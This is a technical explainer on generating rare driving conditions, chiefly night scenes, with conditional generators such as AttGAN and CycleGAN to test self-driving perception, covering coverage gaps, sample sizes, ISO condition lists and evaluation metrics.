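# Generating rare driving conditions with conditional generators to test self-driving systems

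## Why recorded driving data leaves rare conditions untested

Developers test self-driving systems largely on recorded driving. A car with cameras collects images on public roads, people mark the vehicles and pedestrians in them, and software compares the system's output with those marks. This works well for the conditions the car happened to meet, mostly ordinary traffic in good light, but badly for a pedestrian in dark clothes on an unlit road in the rain, because few such images exist. A conditional generator can produce more of them. It is a generative model whose output the user controls with an input such as a label, text, a layout or another image. From a photograph of a street at noon, it can make a picture of the same street at night, with the same pedestrian in the road, and the tester then runs the driving system on that picture. The usefulness of this test depends on how well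 the result predicts the system's performance on a real night.

Engineers describe a car's surroundings by conditions, which are properties such as time of day or weather that change how a scene looks. A system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions under which its developer means it to work. If the ODD includes city driving at night and the test set has too few night images to measure performance, the test set has a coverage gap. *Improving Semantic Coverage in AI Test & Evaluation through Generative Augmentation* (2026) includes a deliberately constructed example, a test set of 1,000 day images and 100 night images from BDD100K, a large public collection of driving images. Suppose a detector failed on 5% of the day images and 30% of the night images. The pooled failure rate would be 80 in 1,100, or about 7%, which would hide the much higher failure rate at night.

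### The long tail and the dark

Most miles of driving consist of a few common situations, with a great many uncommon ones spread over the small remainder. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran an automatic filter over 6,391,012 miles of driving logs from Waymo, the American robotaxi company, to find construction zones, debris on the road, sudden cut-ins and similar events. The filter kept 6,888 miles, about 0.1%. Human reviewers accepted only 30% of what it found, which left about 0.03% of the total, or roughly 2,000 miles. Most of the filter's categories are events and none is a lighting condition, so the figure doesn't estimate how rare night driving is.

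Night driving is common on the road but rare in labelled data. George, Khalid and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mitigating Illumination-Induced Domain Shift in Night-Time Pedestrian Detection for Intelligent Vehicles* that day images far outnumber night ones in EuroCity Persons, a large set of street images with marked pedestrians. In *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) include night driving in their collection of long-tail scenarios, along with road closures and accidents. *NightSteps* (2026), a thesis on predicting whether a pedestrian is about to cross, reports that existing predictors learned from daytime data and that there is little evidence on how they perform in the dark.

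Most pedestrian deaths also happen in the dark. NHTSA's *Pedestrians* (2026), a fact sheet from the federal road safety agency, reports that traffic crashes killed 7,080 pedestrians in the United States in 2024, 76% of them in the dark and 20% in daylight. GHSA's *Pedestrian Traffic Fatalities by State* (2026) projects 6,732 deaths for 2025, based on preliminary data from state highway safety offices. The 76% is a share of deaths, not a risk per mile walked. It reflects poor visibility along with other factors common at night, including drinking. In 43% of the fatal pedestrian crashes, the driver, the pedestrian or both had alcohol in their blood. Still, a driving system that detects pedestrians well by day but poorly at night is weakest in the conditions where most pedestrian deaths occur.

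### What a driving test measures

Developers train a system on one set of labelled images, the training set, and measure it on a separate test set, so that the score reflects how it handles new scenes rather than memorised ones. But the same fleet often records both sets, so a condition that is scarce in one is scarce in the other. The shortage weakens the system in that condition and also keeps the test from revealing the weakness. George and colleagues exposed such a weakness by testing two pedestrian detectors on real night images. They measured log-average miss rate, which is roughly the share of pedestrians missed, averaged over a range of false-alarm levels. Training on the full set of real night images instead of day images lowered the rate from 20% to 14% for one detector and from 19% to 16% for the other.

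A detector is the part of a driving system that finds objects in an image and names their class. It draws a box around each object, and scoring starts with the overlap between that box and the one a human annotator drew:

overlap (IoU) = area common to both boxes ÷ area covered by the two together

A box commonly counts as a detection if this ratio exceeds 0.5. For a pedestrian 40 pixels wide, a box of the right size that sits 10 pixels too far to the left has a ratio of 30/50, or 0.6, and counts as a detection. At 15 pixels, the ratio drops to 25/55, about 0.45, and the result counts as two errors, a false box and a missed pedestrian.

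Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that it finds. The two can differ widely. In *Scenic*, Fremont, Yue and colleagues (2019) describe an image of one car that their detector identified as three, so recall was 100% and precision was 33.3%. Each box has a confidence value, and the user sets a threshold below which boxes are ignored. Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the threshold varies, for one class of object. Fremont and colleagues warn against confusing AP with the average of the precision over the test images. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over the classes. It runs from 0 to 1, though many papers print it as a percentage. The protocol of COCO, a widely used image benchmark, also averages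 over stricter overlap thresholds, up to 0.95, so scores from different protocols are not comparable.

Shapiro, Showgan and Mullick (2025), in *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions*, used the COCO protocol to test a detector on ACDC, a public collection of real street images in adverse conditions. The detector, trained on all the conditions, reached an AP of 25.6% at night, 36.1% in rain, 47.0% in snow and 53.0% in fog, but only 32.3% in clear weather. Fog does not make objects easier for a camera to see, and Shapiro and colleagues call the fog scores unexpectedly high. A likely reason is that the foggy images show different streets with different traffic. Scores by condition on recorded data therefore reflect both the condition and the scenes, and only a test that changes the condition while keeping the street the same can separate the two effects.

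All of these scores come from single images, but a car drives on a sequence of them, and a detector that misses a pedestrian in one frame and finds her a tenth of a second later may do no harm. In a closed-loop test, the system's actions change what it sees next, so if it brakes late, the next frame shows the pedestrian nearer. This requires a simulator, a test track or a public road. Many researchers settle for an open-loop test, in which the system plans a path from recorded frames but the plan doesn't change the recording, and they score the distance between the planned path and the one the recorded car took. Xu and colleagues object that several paths are often reasonable and the recording contains only one. Wagner and colleagues compared this distance with a closed-loop driving score in simulated scenarios and found a correlation of −0.45. A negative correlation is expected, since a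 larger distance should mean worse driving, but the distance accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the score.

Wagner and colleagues argue that decisions in unusual situations, not perception, have long been the bottleneck in self-driving. If they are right, testing a detector at night covers the smaller part of the problem. But decisions still depend on perception, because a planner working from the detector's output cannot steer around a pedestrian the detector missed.

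### How many examples are enough

Suppose a detector fails on 1% of the images taken under some condition. The chance that it gets through *n* independent images without a failure is 0.99 to the power *n*. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, a tester needs

1 − 0.99ⁿ ≥ 0.95, which gives n = 299.

As a rule of thumb, the number of images needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure is three divided by the failure rate. The 100 night images in the BDD100K example would have only a 63% chance of revealing a failure that occurs in 1% of images. If a system has no failures on those 100 images, its failure rate could still be almost 3% at the 95% confidence level, while no failures on the 1,000 day images would lower that limit to 0.3%. Testing 299 images makes a 1% failure likely to appear at least once, but measuring that rate to within half a percentage point takes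 about 1,500.

If the condition appears in one recorded frame in 10,000, collecting 299 examples by ordinary driving takes about 3 million frames. At ten frames a second, that is 83 hours on the road, which seems manageable.

That estimate is far too optimistic, because neighbouring video frames are not independent. Two frames a tenth of a second apart show the same pedestrian in the same coat under the same street lamp, and a detector that fails on one will probably fail on the other. If each encounter with the condition lasts 20 seconds, it supplies 200 frames but only about one independent example. The fleet would need about 600 million frames, or some 16,600 hours of driving, to record 299 encounters.

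Frames from the same drive are correlated, so they carry less information than independent frames would. With *m* frames per drive and a correlation *r* between the outcomes of frames from the same drive, *N* frames are worth about N ÷ (1 + (m − 1)r) independent ones. *DarkDriving* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contains 9,538 pairs of matching day and night images from 23 pairs of drives at about 9 miles an hour, with the car moving some 40 centimetres between consecutive daytime frames. Assuming a correlation of 0.5, the 9,538 pairs carry about as much information as 46 independent pairs. Wang and colleagues also split each drive's frames at random between training and test sets, so the training set may contain near-copies of test images, and the test score would then partly measure memorization.

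### Recording, rendering or generating the missing examples

Testers can record conditions they know are missing from their data, and ACDC was collected this way. *NPSim* (2025) reports that ACDC has 4,006 images, spread evenly over fog, rain, snow and night. Of the 1,006 night images, 400 are for training, 106 for validation and 500 for testing. Shapiro and colleagues measured their night score on the validation images, so it is based on only 106 images. One reason these numbers are so small is that night images are hard to label by hand, because annotators also have trouble seeing pedestrians in the dark.

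Staging the scene gives more control. For *DarkDriving*, Wang and colleagues spent eight days on a closed 69-acre test field, where they adjusted street lamps and the headlights of parked cars to create 12 lighting set-ups. An automated car repeated its daytime path at night, and software matched images taken within 5 centimetres of each other. Four people then spent five hours each removing mismatched pairs. The lighting and camera noise in the images are real. But the other cars stood still, and the dataset labels only cars, so it cannot be used to test whether a detector finds pedestrians. Shapiro and colleagues say that recording in adverse conditions is costly and unsafe. Some scenes are also too dangerous to stage, such as a person crossing in front of a car to test whether it stops.

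A graphics simulator removes the danger of driving in rare conditions. It draws the scene from three-dimensional models, so it has the exact position of every object and can label the images automatically. Shapiro and colleagues logged the movements of all cars and pedestrians in CARLA, an open driving simulator, and replayed the same traffic in fog, in rain and at night. However, they found that the CARLA images were not very photorealistic. Someone also has to build every street and type of car the simulator shows.

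A conditional generator learns what night looks like from photographs, using methods that range from image translation to full video synthesis. It can start from a recorded street with real road users and reuse the labels people have already made. However, nothing prevents it from altering other parts of the scene. Shapiro and colleagues report that diffusion models, a common type of image generator, hallucinate in dense traffic. The one they used had trouble with bicycle riders, so they blended the simulator's original pixels back in where riders appeared. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, a survey of 91 studies by Song, Ye and colleagues (2025), reports that generative models also generalise poorly to conditions underrepresented in their training data. The conditions a tester most wants to generate are therefore likely to be those with the least training data. Night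 is a favourable case because unlabelled night photographs are plentiful even where labelled ones are not.

### An early test by stated condition

The idea of specifying a test set by condition predates the present generators. Fremont and colleagues first described the programming language Scenic in a Berkeley technical report of April 2018. The tester writes down what a scene must contain (for example, a car 20 to 40 metres ahead and within 5 degrees of the direction of the road), and software fills in the rest at random, producing as many scenes as needed. A simulator then turns the scenes into images. In a later version of the work, *Scenic*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) note that conditions that are rare in the world are no harder to generate, as long as the language can express them. The tester can also describe the whole ODD and search it for failures.

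The 2018 experiment used the video game Grand Theft Auto V as the simulator. The researchers trained the car detector squeezeDet on 4,000 rendered images of one to four cars at various times of day and in various weather. They then tested it on 200 images of the same general kind and on two other sets, one showing sunny conditions at noon and the other showing rain at midnight.

| Test set | Precision | Recall |
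|---|---|---|
| General mix | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Noon, sun | 85.7% | 94.3% |
| Midnight, rain | 72.8% | 92.8% |

The detector's precision fell by 13 points between dry noon scenes and rainy midnight scenes, while its recall fell by less than two. It found nearly as many cars on rainy nights but drew many more wrong boxes. Fremont and colleagues suspected that the training set had too few rainy nights, because their default weather settings made rain less likely than sun. Darkness and rain changed together, so the test cannot separate their effects, and it covered only cars. The most important limitation is that the detector was trained and tested in the same video game, so the scores compare two kinds of rendered weather and do not measure performance on real streets.

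### Three claims about a generated test

The fall in precision at midnight supports only the claim that the detector scores worse on images made to show midnight. A conditional generator can easily produce such a fall, which means little on its own because any damage to an image lowers the score. If the generator smears a pedestrian into the background, the detector will miss her, but that miss is not evidence of how well it detects pedestrians at night.

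The claim that a generated test predicts a detector's score under the real condition is much stronger. Supporting it requires labelled images from real nights, which are scarce, and a comparison of the same detector's scores on the real and generated images. Some testers would accept a test that only ranks detectors correctly. Scores on generated images might be five points too low for every detector and still put ten detectors in the right order, which is enough to choose among them but not to decide whether the best one is safe.

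A generator that accurately predicts a detector's score on real data may still not reveal failures that recorded data would have missed. Suppose a detector misses 20 of 100 pedestrians on real night images and 20 of 100 on generated ones. The scores match, but the detector may be missing distant pedestrians in the real images and nearby ones, which the generator rendered badly, in the generated images. A generator whose average score is far off may also reveal a real blind spot. To establish that a generator has found a new failure, the tester has to confirm the failure by reproducing it under the real condition and show that the existing recordings did not already contain it. This takes much less real data than measuring a failure rate. Staging one suspected scene at night with a dummy on a closed track can confirm that a failure exists, whereas an open-ended search would need hundreds of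 independent encounters.

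## Finding which conditions a test set lacks

Before generating any images, a tester has to compare the test set with a list of conditions to find which ones it lacks. International standards supply such lists. The tester can count the images showing each condition if they are labelled with time of day and weather, but otherwise has to work out the conditions from the images themselves.

### Lists of conditions

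ISO 34503, part of the International Organization for Standardization's series on test scenarios for automated vehicles, divides an ODD into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements (ISO, 2023). Scenery is everything with a fixed position, such as roads, junctions and signs. Environmental conditions include rainfall, snowfall, particles in the air and illumination. Dynamic elements are the vehicle itself and the other traffic participants. Listing rainfall without a limit includes every intensity of rain in the ODD, so a developer whose system can handle only light rain has to give a figure, such as less than 2.5 millimetres an hour. Every condition needs an objective measurement, so "night" on its own is too vague. ISO also requires a comparison of the test scenarios with the ODD to see how much of it they cover.

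Other parts of the series cover how to use the list. ISO 34502 (ISO, 2022) describes an overall safety evaluation process, though only for limited-access highways, where pedestrians are rare. ISO 34504 (ISO, 2024) covers how to categorise scenarios. The Dutch research organisation TNO explains in *New ISO 34504 provides guidance for safety assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2024) that this standard uses tags, and that knowing which tags affect a vehicle's behaviour helps testers group the scenarios. ISO 34505 (ISO, 2025) adds criteria for ranking scenarios, including how often they occur and how likely they are to end in a collision.

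Researchers already choose what to generate from these lists. Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*, took their conditions from the sections on scenery and environment and produced simulator images of 52 of them. (They cite the source as ISO 34505, but those sections are in ISO 34503.)

If images are labelled by condition, testers can find gaps by counting the images for each condition. *A-BDD* (2024) reports fewer than 100 rainy and fewer than 20 foggy images in the part of BDD100K that has a class label for every pixel. A failure that occurs in 1% of foggy scenes has an 18% chance of appearing in a set of 20 independent foggy images.

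### Why testers cover pairs

A detector may cope with darkness and with rain but fail when they occur together, so the tester also has to count combinations. Three times of day, three kinds of weather and three kinds of traffic participant make 27 combinations. Adding five kinds of road surface makes 135. In *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets*, Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues used ten such factors to describe a child crossing in front of a car, which gave 11,520 combinations. They assumed that a wet or icy road always reflects light, which ruled out 2,304 combinations and left 9,216. At 299 images per combination, the first 27 would need about 8,000 images and the 9,216 would need almost 2.8 million.

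Pairwise testing reduces this by requiring only that every pair of values appears somewhere in the test set. For the 27 cells, nine scenes are enough:

| | Clear | Rain | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | pedestrian | cyclist | car |
| Dusk | cyclist | car | pedestrian |
| Night | car | pedestrian | cyclist |

Every time of day is paired with every kind of weather, and each participant appears once in every row and column. There are 27 pairs in total and each scene contains three, so at least nine scenes are needed to cover them all.

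The saving grows with the number of factors. Gladisch and colleagues had 9,216 combinations and needed 21 scenes to cover all pairs, 73 to cover all triples and 210 to cover all sets of four. A random set of 21 scenes typically missed about 28 of the 321 possible pairs, and even a random set of 100 sometimes missed one or two. The same software can also find gaps in an existing test set. The researchers' eight existing scenes contained 175 of the pairs, and the software listed 15 more scenes that would supply the rest. *ComOpT* (2021) applies the same idea to the planning and control parts of a driving system, again leaving out impossible combinations.

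The case for testing only pairs of conditions comes from conventional software, including software for spacecraft and medical devices, where most faults involve only one or two factors. However, LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* describes a medical device fault that appeared only when four settings had particular values, which a pairwise test would probably miss. It is also unclear whether the pattern holds for neural networks, since Gladisch and colleagues counted combinations of conditions, not detector failures. Testing only pairs can leave larger combinations untested. The table above, for example, includes a pedestrian on a rainy night but none on a clear night.

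Gladisch and colleagues also analysed Cityscapes, a public set of street images, by recording which of 34 object classes appeared in each image. The 464 validation images covered 82.9% of the pairs, although none contained a tunnel. One image is enough to cover a pair, but not to measure a failure rate, and Gladisch and colleagues say they are interested in each individual test rather than an aggregate score. A set with full pairwise coverage could still have only one image of a pedestrian at night, so pairwise coverage helps a tester choose the cells but not decide how many images each one needs.

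### Labelling conditions automatically

Many test sets have boxes around pedestrians but don't record the weather or time of day. *Improving Semantic Coverage in AI Test & Evaluation through Generative Augmentation*, by Connor Hashemi and colleagues at the software company Kitware, describes a method for finding gaps in such data. The researchers tested it on 1,000 day and 100 night images from BDD100K, using the dataset's own labels only to check the results.

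The tester begins by writing pairs of opposite descriptions. Hashemi and colleagues used eight: day or night, clear or rainy, summer or winter, damaged or undamaged objects, sharp or blurry, with or without vegetation, with or without lens flare, and low or high density. A vision-language model, a network trained to match images with text, then converts every image and every description into a list of numbers called an embedding. The similarity of an image embedding *a* and a text embedding *b* is the cosine of the angle between them:

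similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Each image gets the description in the pair that is more similar to it. The difference between the two similarities is used as a measure of confidence.

This worked very well for night. The model labelled 101 of the 1,100 images as night, with a precision and recall of 98%. It was less accurate for rain. In a separate set of 1,000 clear and 100 rainy images, it labelled 92 as rainy, with a precision of 78% and a recall of 72%, so it missed 28 rainy images and wrongly labelled 20 clear ones as rainy. Most errors occurred where the two similarities were close, so a person could check those images. The results also revealed mistakes in BDD100K's labels, because most of the images the model labelled as night in a set marked as daytime were in fact night images.

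A tester can combine these labels to count rainy nights, but the errors compound. If the errors are independent and rain is as easy to recognise in the dark as in daylight, only about 71% of rainy night images would receive both labels.

### Which conditions affect the model

To decide which scarce conditions are worth generating, Hashemi and colleagues look at the embeddings that the model under test, or a stand-in for it, computes from each image before producing its output. If night images are close together in this space, darkness strongly affects what the model computes, and the researchers expect it to affect the results too.

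They group the embeddings with k-means, an algorithm that places a chosen number of centres (here six), assigns each image to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its images and repeats until the groups settle. For each condition they then calculate:

cluster recall = images of the condition in the cluster that holds most of them ÷ all images of the condition

Night had a cluster recall of 81%, and rain came next with 50%. Day scored very low, because 1,000 images spread over several clusters. Hashemi and colleagues consider this an advantage, since the measure gives higher scores to scarce conditions, which they want to find.

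The 81% for darkness is weaker evidence than it appears. The BDD100K embeddings came from ResNet-18, a network trained to classify everyday photographs, not from the detector under test. The result therefore shows that darkness affects a general image classifier, which makes an effect on the detector likely but doesn't demonstrate it. Cluster recall also depends on cluster size. If one cluster held half of the images, a condition with no effect would score about 50%, which is what rain scored.

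The choice of network matters even more for weather. ResNet-18 placed clear and rainy images too close together to be useful, so Hashemi and colleagues replaced it with a network trained to recognise weather. Rain then reached 71.7%. But the new network separates rainy images because it was trained to, so its clusters provide little evidence about whether rain affects a detector.

### Drift, coverage and completeness

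After identifying night as the gap, Hashemi and colleagues turned the day images into night images with a generator they had trained on real day and night photographs from BDD100K. They then calculated three measures to decide whether to add the night images to the test set, using DataEval, an open-source toolkit for checking datasets. All three measures use the same kind of embedding as the clustering step.

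- **Drift** is the difference between two groups of embeddings, here those of the candidate images and those of the real night images. A low value means that the two groups occupy much the same region.
- **Coverage radius** is the distance from an image to its 20th nearest neighbour. A small radius means that the test set has many similar images. DataEval's documentation suggests 20 to 50 neighbours as a minimum.
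- **Completeness** is the share of the embedding space that contains any images. The software cuts each dimension into intervals, which divides the space into boxes, and counts the boxes with at least one image in them.

| Images | Drift from real night | Coverage radius of night | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real night | – | 0.334 | 0.091 |
| Real night + real day | 0.514 | 0.334 | 0.582 |
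| Real night + generated night | 0.122 | 0.255 | 0.616 |
| All three | – | 0.255 | 0.702 |

Adding generated night images reduced the coverage radius of night by 24%, while adding real day images did not reduce it. The generated images were also much closer to real night images than the day images were. The completeness of the whole test set rose from 0.582 to 0.702.

Hashemi and colleagues accept a batch of generated images if it has lower drift and radius than the day images and increases completeness. This standard is easy to meet, because the generated images only have to resemble night more than daytime photographs do. A stricter standard would compare their drift with the drift between two separate sets of real night photographs.

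Completeness is the least informative of the three measures, because it tends to rise whenever the test set grows, whether or not the added images are any good. With ten dimensions, each cut in two, there are 1,024 boxes, so 100 images could fill at most a tenth of them however varied they were. A newer version of DataEval measures completeness by how evenly the embeddings spread in all directions instead of by counting boxes, so values from the two versions are not comparable.

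### Wrong images and unlisted conditions

New images can fill more of the embedding space and still be incorrect. Suppose the generator paints over a pedestrian 40 pixels wide and 100 tall in a 1,280 by 720 image. She takes up 0.4% of the image, so its embedding may hardly change, and all three measures could improve even though her label is now wrong.

Hashemi and colleagues showed how the measures respond to unsuitable images by applying a generator trained on wildlife cameras, whose night pictures are mostly grey infrared images, to the BDD100K street scenes. Drift rose to 0.949, far worse than for ordinary day images, so the acceptance rule would have rejected the batch. However, the coverage radius fell from 0.334 to 0.298, which counts as an improvement. Drift did not reliably predict detection performance either, since detectors scored about the same on these images as on real night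 images. The researchers conclude that embeddings of whole images miss the fine detail that detection depends on, and suggest measuring embeddings of individual objects instead.

The method also works poorly for conditions that are absent from the test set. Cluster recall needs some images of the condition to cluster, and drift needs real ones for comparison. A test set with 100 night images meets both requirements, but if it has no fog images, the tester would have to find foggy photographs elsewhere.

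A condition that nobody listed is even harder to find. None of the eight pairs of descriptions mentions dark clothing, so the method could never report a shortage of pedestrians wearing it. Hashemi and colleagues argue that conditions with little effect on the embeddings are also less likely to affect performance. That is plausible for a faint drizzle over the whole scene, but less so for dark clothing, which changes only a few pixels that a pedestrian detector needs most. The standards don't provide a complete list either, because ISO acknowledges that no practical ODD definition will cover everything a vehicle may meet.

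Empty boxes can suggest some conditions that are not on the list. DataEval returns the centre of each empty box because it may represent a missing combination of factors. But the box comes with no description of that combination, and it may be empty because the combination is impossible. Crash records are a more direct source of new conditions, and ISO suggests them as a source of test scenarios. A tester who keeps finding dark clothing in reports of pedestrian deaths can add it as a ninth pair of descriptions. However, a vision-language model that missed 28 of 100 rainy scenes may well have trouble recognising a dark coat on a distant pedestrian.

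## Turning day into night with attribute-conditioned networks

If a test set has too few night images, a tester can generate more from its day images. Early attempts used generative adversarial networks (GANs), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. Diffusion models have since overtaken GANs, but the GAN experiments still matter here because their training objectives are short enough to write out. Many of the errors in generated night scenes follow from those objectives.

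### Two networks in competition

A GAN consists of two neural networks. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image. The discriminator takes an image, either a real photograph or the generator's output, and estimates the probability that it is real. Training adjusts the discriminator to distinguish real photographs from generated images more accurately. It adjusts the generator to raise the probability that the discriminator assigns to its images, without giving it a correct image to copy.

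A GAN trained on a mixture of day and night streets produces a random mixture of both. Mehdi Mirza and Simon Osindero added control, also in 2014, with the conditional GAN, in which both networks receive an extra input *c*, such as the label "night". *Bidirectional Conditional Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) gives the objective, which in simplified notation is:

min over G, max over D: E[log D(x, c)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z, c), c))]

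Here *x* is a real image with condition *c*, *z* is the list of random numbers, G is the generator, D is the discriminator and E is an average over examples. If the discriminator assigns every real image a probability of 0.9 and every generated one 0.1, the sum is 2 × log 0.9, or −0.21. If it cannot distinguish them and assigns 0.5 to every image, the sum drops to −1.39. The discriminator is trained to raise the sum, while the generator is trained to lower it.

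According to *How well do generative models solve inverse problems* (2026), a discriminator that receives the condition has to assess both whether the image is realistic and whether it fits the condition. A convincing picture of a sunlit street should therefore get a low probability if its label is "night". But *Stacked Generative Adversarial Networks* (2016) points out that a generator can ignore its condition and still produce plausible output. To discourage this, it proposes an additional loss, a penalty that training tries to reduce. Another network predicts the condition from the generated output, and the loss grows as the prediction departs from the requested condition.

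### A label for day and night

AttGAN, which Zhenliang He and colleagues published in 2017 for editing faces, uses a similar check. It changes one attribute of a photograph and is meant to leave everything else alone. *Attribute-Controlled Traffic Data Augmentation Using Conditional Generative Models* (Mukherjee, Joshi and colleagues, 2019) applied AttGAN to street images from BDD100K, with day or night as the attribute. AugGAN had already used a GAN to turn day streets into night ones in 2018, but the 2019 network could also produce stages in between.

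AttGAN's generator has two halves. An encoder compresses the image into a set of numbers, and a decoder builds a new image from those numbers and a label:

new image = decoder(encoder(original image), label)

During training, the network processes each image with its own label and with the opposite one. Three losses steer it:

- The reconstruction loss applies when the label is unchanged. A day image with the label "day" should come back as it was, so the loss is the average absolute difference between the pixels of the input and output.
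- The attribute-classification loss applies when the label has changed. A separate classifier estimates the probability that the output shows the requested time of day, and the loss is minus the logarithm of that probability. It is 0.1 if the classifier gives "night" a probability of 0.9, and 2.3 if it gives 0.1.
- The adversarial loss comes from a discriminator that scores how realistic the output is.

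AttGAN thus splits the work of a conditional discriminator between two networks, one that checks the label and one that checks realism. No loss compares a generated night image with a correct one, because no photograph exists of the same car at the same moment in the dark. The car keeps its shape mainly because the same encoder and decoder also have to reproduce the day image accurately. Connections that carry fine detail directly from the encoder to the decoder also help preserve its shape.

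Mukherjee and colleagues trained the network on crops of cars and traffic signs instead of whole street scenes, so that it would learn the objects and not the background. They cut out each object using BDD100K's bounding boxes, added 30 pixels on each side to make the change in light visible, and resized the crops to 128 × 128 pixels. The user turns a day crop into a night one by switching its label. In the published examples, the tail lights also come on, which would not happen if the image were only darkened.

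The label is a number from 0 to 1, so the user can also slide it between day and night. As it moves from night towards day, tail lights dim and the sky clears. A tester could use this to find how dark a scene has to be before a detector fails to detect a car. However, the dataset labels images only as day or night, so ordinary label flipping would not train the network on values in between. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore multiplied the labels during training by random values from a truncated normal distribution, a bell curve cut off at fixed limits. They preferred it to a uniform distribution because real images cluster around day and night, and they report smoother transitions as a result. But they show this only with example images and don't state the width of the curve. ISO 34503 would also require a measured light level for a condition in an ODD, and the halfway setting has none.

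The result was BDD++, in which every real crop has a generated counterpart with the opposite label:

| Object | Real day | Generated night | Real night | Generated day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 54,563 | 54,563 | 19,178 | 19,178 |
| Traffic signs | 7,358 | 7,358 | 5,003 | 5,003 |

BDD++ has 73,741 car crops for each time of day, including generated ones, which make up 74% of the night crops. It contains no pedestrians. The object fills most of each crop, so the set suits a classifier, which only names an object, better than a detector.

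In the 2019 paper, Mukherjee and colleagues present only example images as evidence and do not test a detector or any other driving software. Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images*, credit this line of work with better robustness, but they cite the group's 2022 journal article, which reports different experiments.

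### Later experiments with AttGAN

Mukherjee, Joshi and colleagues (2019) first tested the images on classifiers in *Semantic Domain Adaptation for Deep Classifiers via GAN-based Data Augmentation*. They trained a classifier on day crops, added either real or generated night crops, and tested it on real night crops. They scored each class with F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR ÷ (P + R). For people, F1 rose from 0.63 without night crops to 0.66 with real ones and 0.77 with generated ones. For traffic lights, it rose from 0.50 to 0.68 with real crops but only 0.57 with generated ones. The larger number of generated night crops of people, 7,245 against 4,378 real ones, may explain part of their advantage. Quantity cannot explain the result for traffic lights, where generated crops also outnumbered real ones by more than two to one, but the generator may have drawn the lamps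 badly.

The journal article, Mukherjee, Joshi and colleagues (2022), *Generative Semantic Domain Adaptation for Perception in Autonomous Driving*, reverses the result for traffic lights, with 0.73 for generated crops. It also adds a detector, RetinaNet, and a version of AttGAN that the group retrained on whole images. The detector learned from day images plus an equal number of night images from one of three sources, and was then tested on buses, cars and trucks in real night images:

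| Night images in training | mAP at 256 × 256 pixels | mAP at 512 × 512 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7% | 9.2% |
| Real | 17.0% | 9.9% |
| AttGAN | 14.0% | 11.0% |
| Day images with altered brightness | 9.7% | 8.9% |

These are training results, but they bear on testing, because generated images can only improve detection on real nights if they resemble real night images in some useful way. At the smaller size, the AttGAN images improved detection about half as much as real ones did. The results at the larger size are harder to interpret, because adding real night images lowered the score for trucks from 7.7% to 2.1%, which suggests that individual scores vary a good deal between training runs.

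The comparison with simple darkening is also weaker than it looks. Mukherjee and colleagues raised each pixel's brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1, to a random power, which they report drawing from a normal distribution centred on 1. Powers above 1 darken an image but powers below 1 brighten it, so about half of their "night" images would have come out brighter than the originals.

To test robustness, Mukherjee and colleagues sampled AttGAN's settings at random and kept those that a classifier handled worst. The classifier trained only on day crops scored 13.5% on this test, and the one trained with AttGAN night crops scored 29.5%. Because AttGAN made both the night crops used in training and the test images, part of the gain could come from the classifier having learned quirks of AttGAN's images. The test cannot show how much of the gain would carry over to real night images.

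### Translating without matching photographs

One way to preserve the contents of a scene is to train on matching pairs of images. The conditional GAN pix2pix learns to translate images this way, with a penalty for any difference between its output and the correct image. For day and night, this requires photographs of the same street with the same traffic in both conditions, which ordinary driving almost never provides. CycleGAN, published in 2017, needs only separate collections of day and night photographs.

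CycleGAN trains two generators together. G turns day into night and F turns night into day, and each has its own discriminator. These discriminators alone would not be enough, because G could turn every day street into the same convincing night street. The network therefore translates each image there and back, and the cycle-consistency loss measures what has changed. Boulahbal (2023), in *On depth prediction for autonomous driving using self-supervised learning*, writes it as:

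cycle loss = E|F(G(x)) − x| + E|G(F(y)) − y|

where *x* is a day image and *y* a night image. The full objective adds this loss, multiplied by a weight λ, to the adversarial losses of the two generators. If G turned all streets into one, F could not recover the originals and the first term would be large.

The cycle loss uses the translated image, whereas AttGAN's reconstruction loss uses only the image generated with the original label. But the cycle loss still compares day images with day images and night images with night images. A pedestrian in a day image has to reappear when F turns the night version back into day, but she doesn't have to be clearly visible in the night version, which the tester will use.

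### Giving vehicles more weight

The cycle loss treats all pixels equally, so sky and road dominate it. Xu, Souly and Brahma (2021) tried to correct this in *Reliability of GAN Generated Data to Train and Validate Perception Systems*, a study at Volkswagen's innovation centre in California. They took a network already trained on day and night images from BDD100K and Mapillary, another collection of street images, and trained it further on 1,800 unlabelled pairs of day and night images from their own car. They used random crops of 360 × 360 pixels and chose the final version of the network by eye.

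Their version of the cycle loss gives each pixel a weight:

weighted cycle loss = E[sum over pixels of w × |F(G(x)) − x|]

The weight *w* is 10 for cars, motorcycles and larger vehicles, and 1 for everything else. A motorcycle 40 pixels wide and 60 tall makes up about 2% of a 360 × 360 crop. With the higher weight, it accounts for about 16% of the total weight if there are no other vehicles in the crop. To locate the vehicles in the unlabelled day photographs, Xu and colleagues used a detector trained on day images. They expected that detector to be unreliable at night, so they applied the weights only when translating images from day to night and back.

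Xu and colleagues trained detectors on real day images and generated night images, then tested them on real night images. The mAP rose from 0.445 with the ordinary loss to 0.455 with the weighted one. They call this increase marginal, and it may be due to chance. They report no spread for these two scores, but repeated runs in their other experiments on night images had standard deviations of about 0.02 to 0.04. The ordinary CycleGAN accounted for most of the improvement over a detector trained without any night images, which scored 0.205. They also tried generated night images as a test set, with inconclusive results.

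The data came from highways, and pedestrians were not among the weighted classes. If a tester used the same weights in a city, a pedestrian pixel would count no more than a pavement pixel and a tenth as much as a car pixel.

### Errors in generated night scenes

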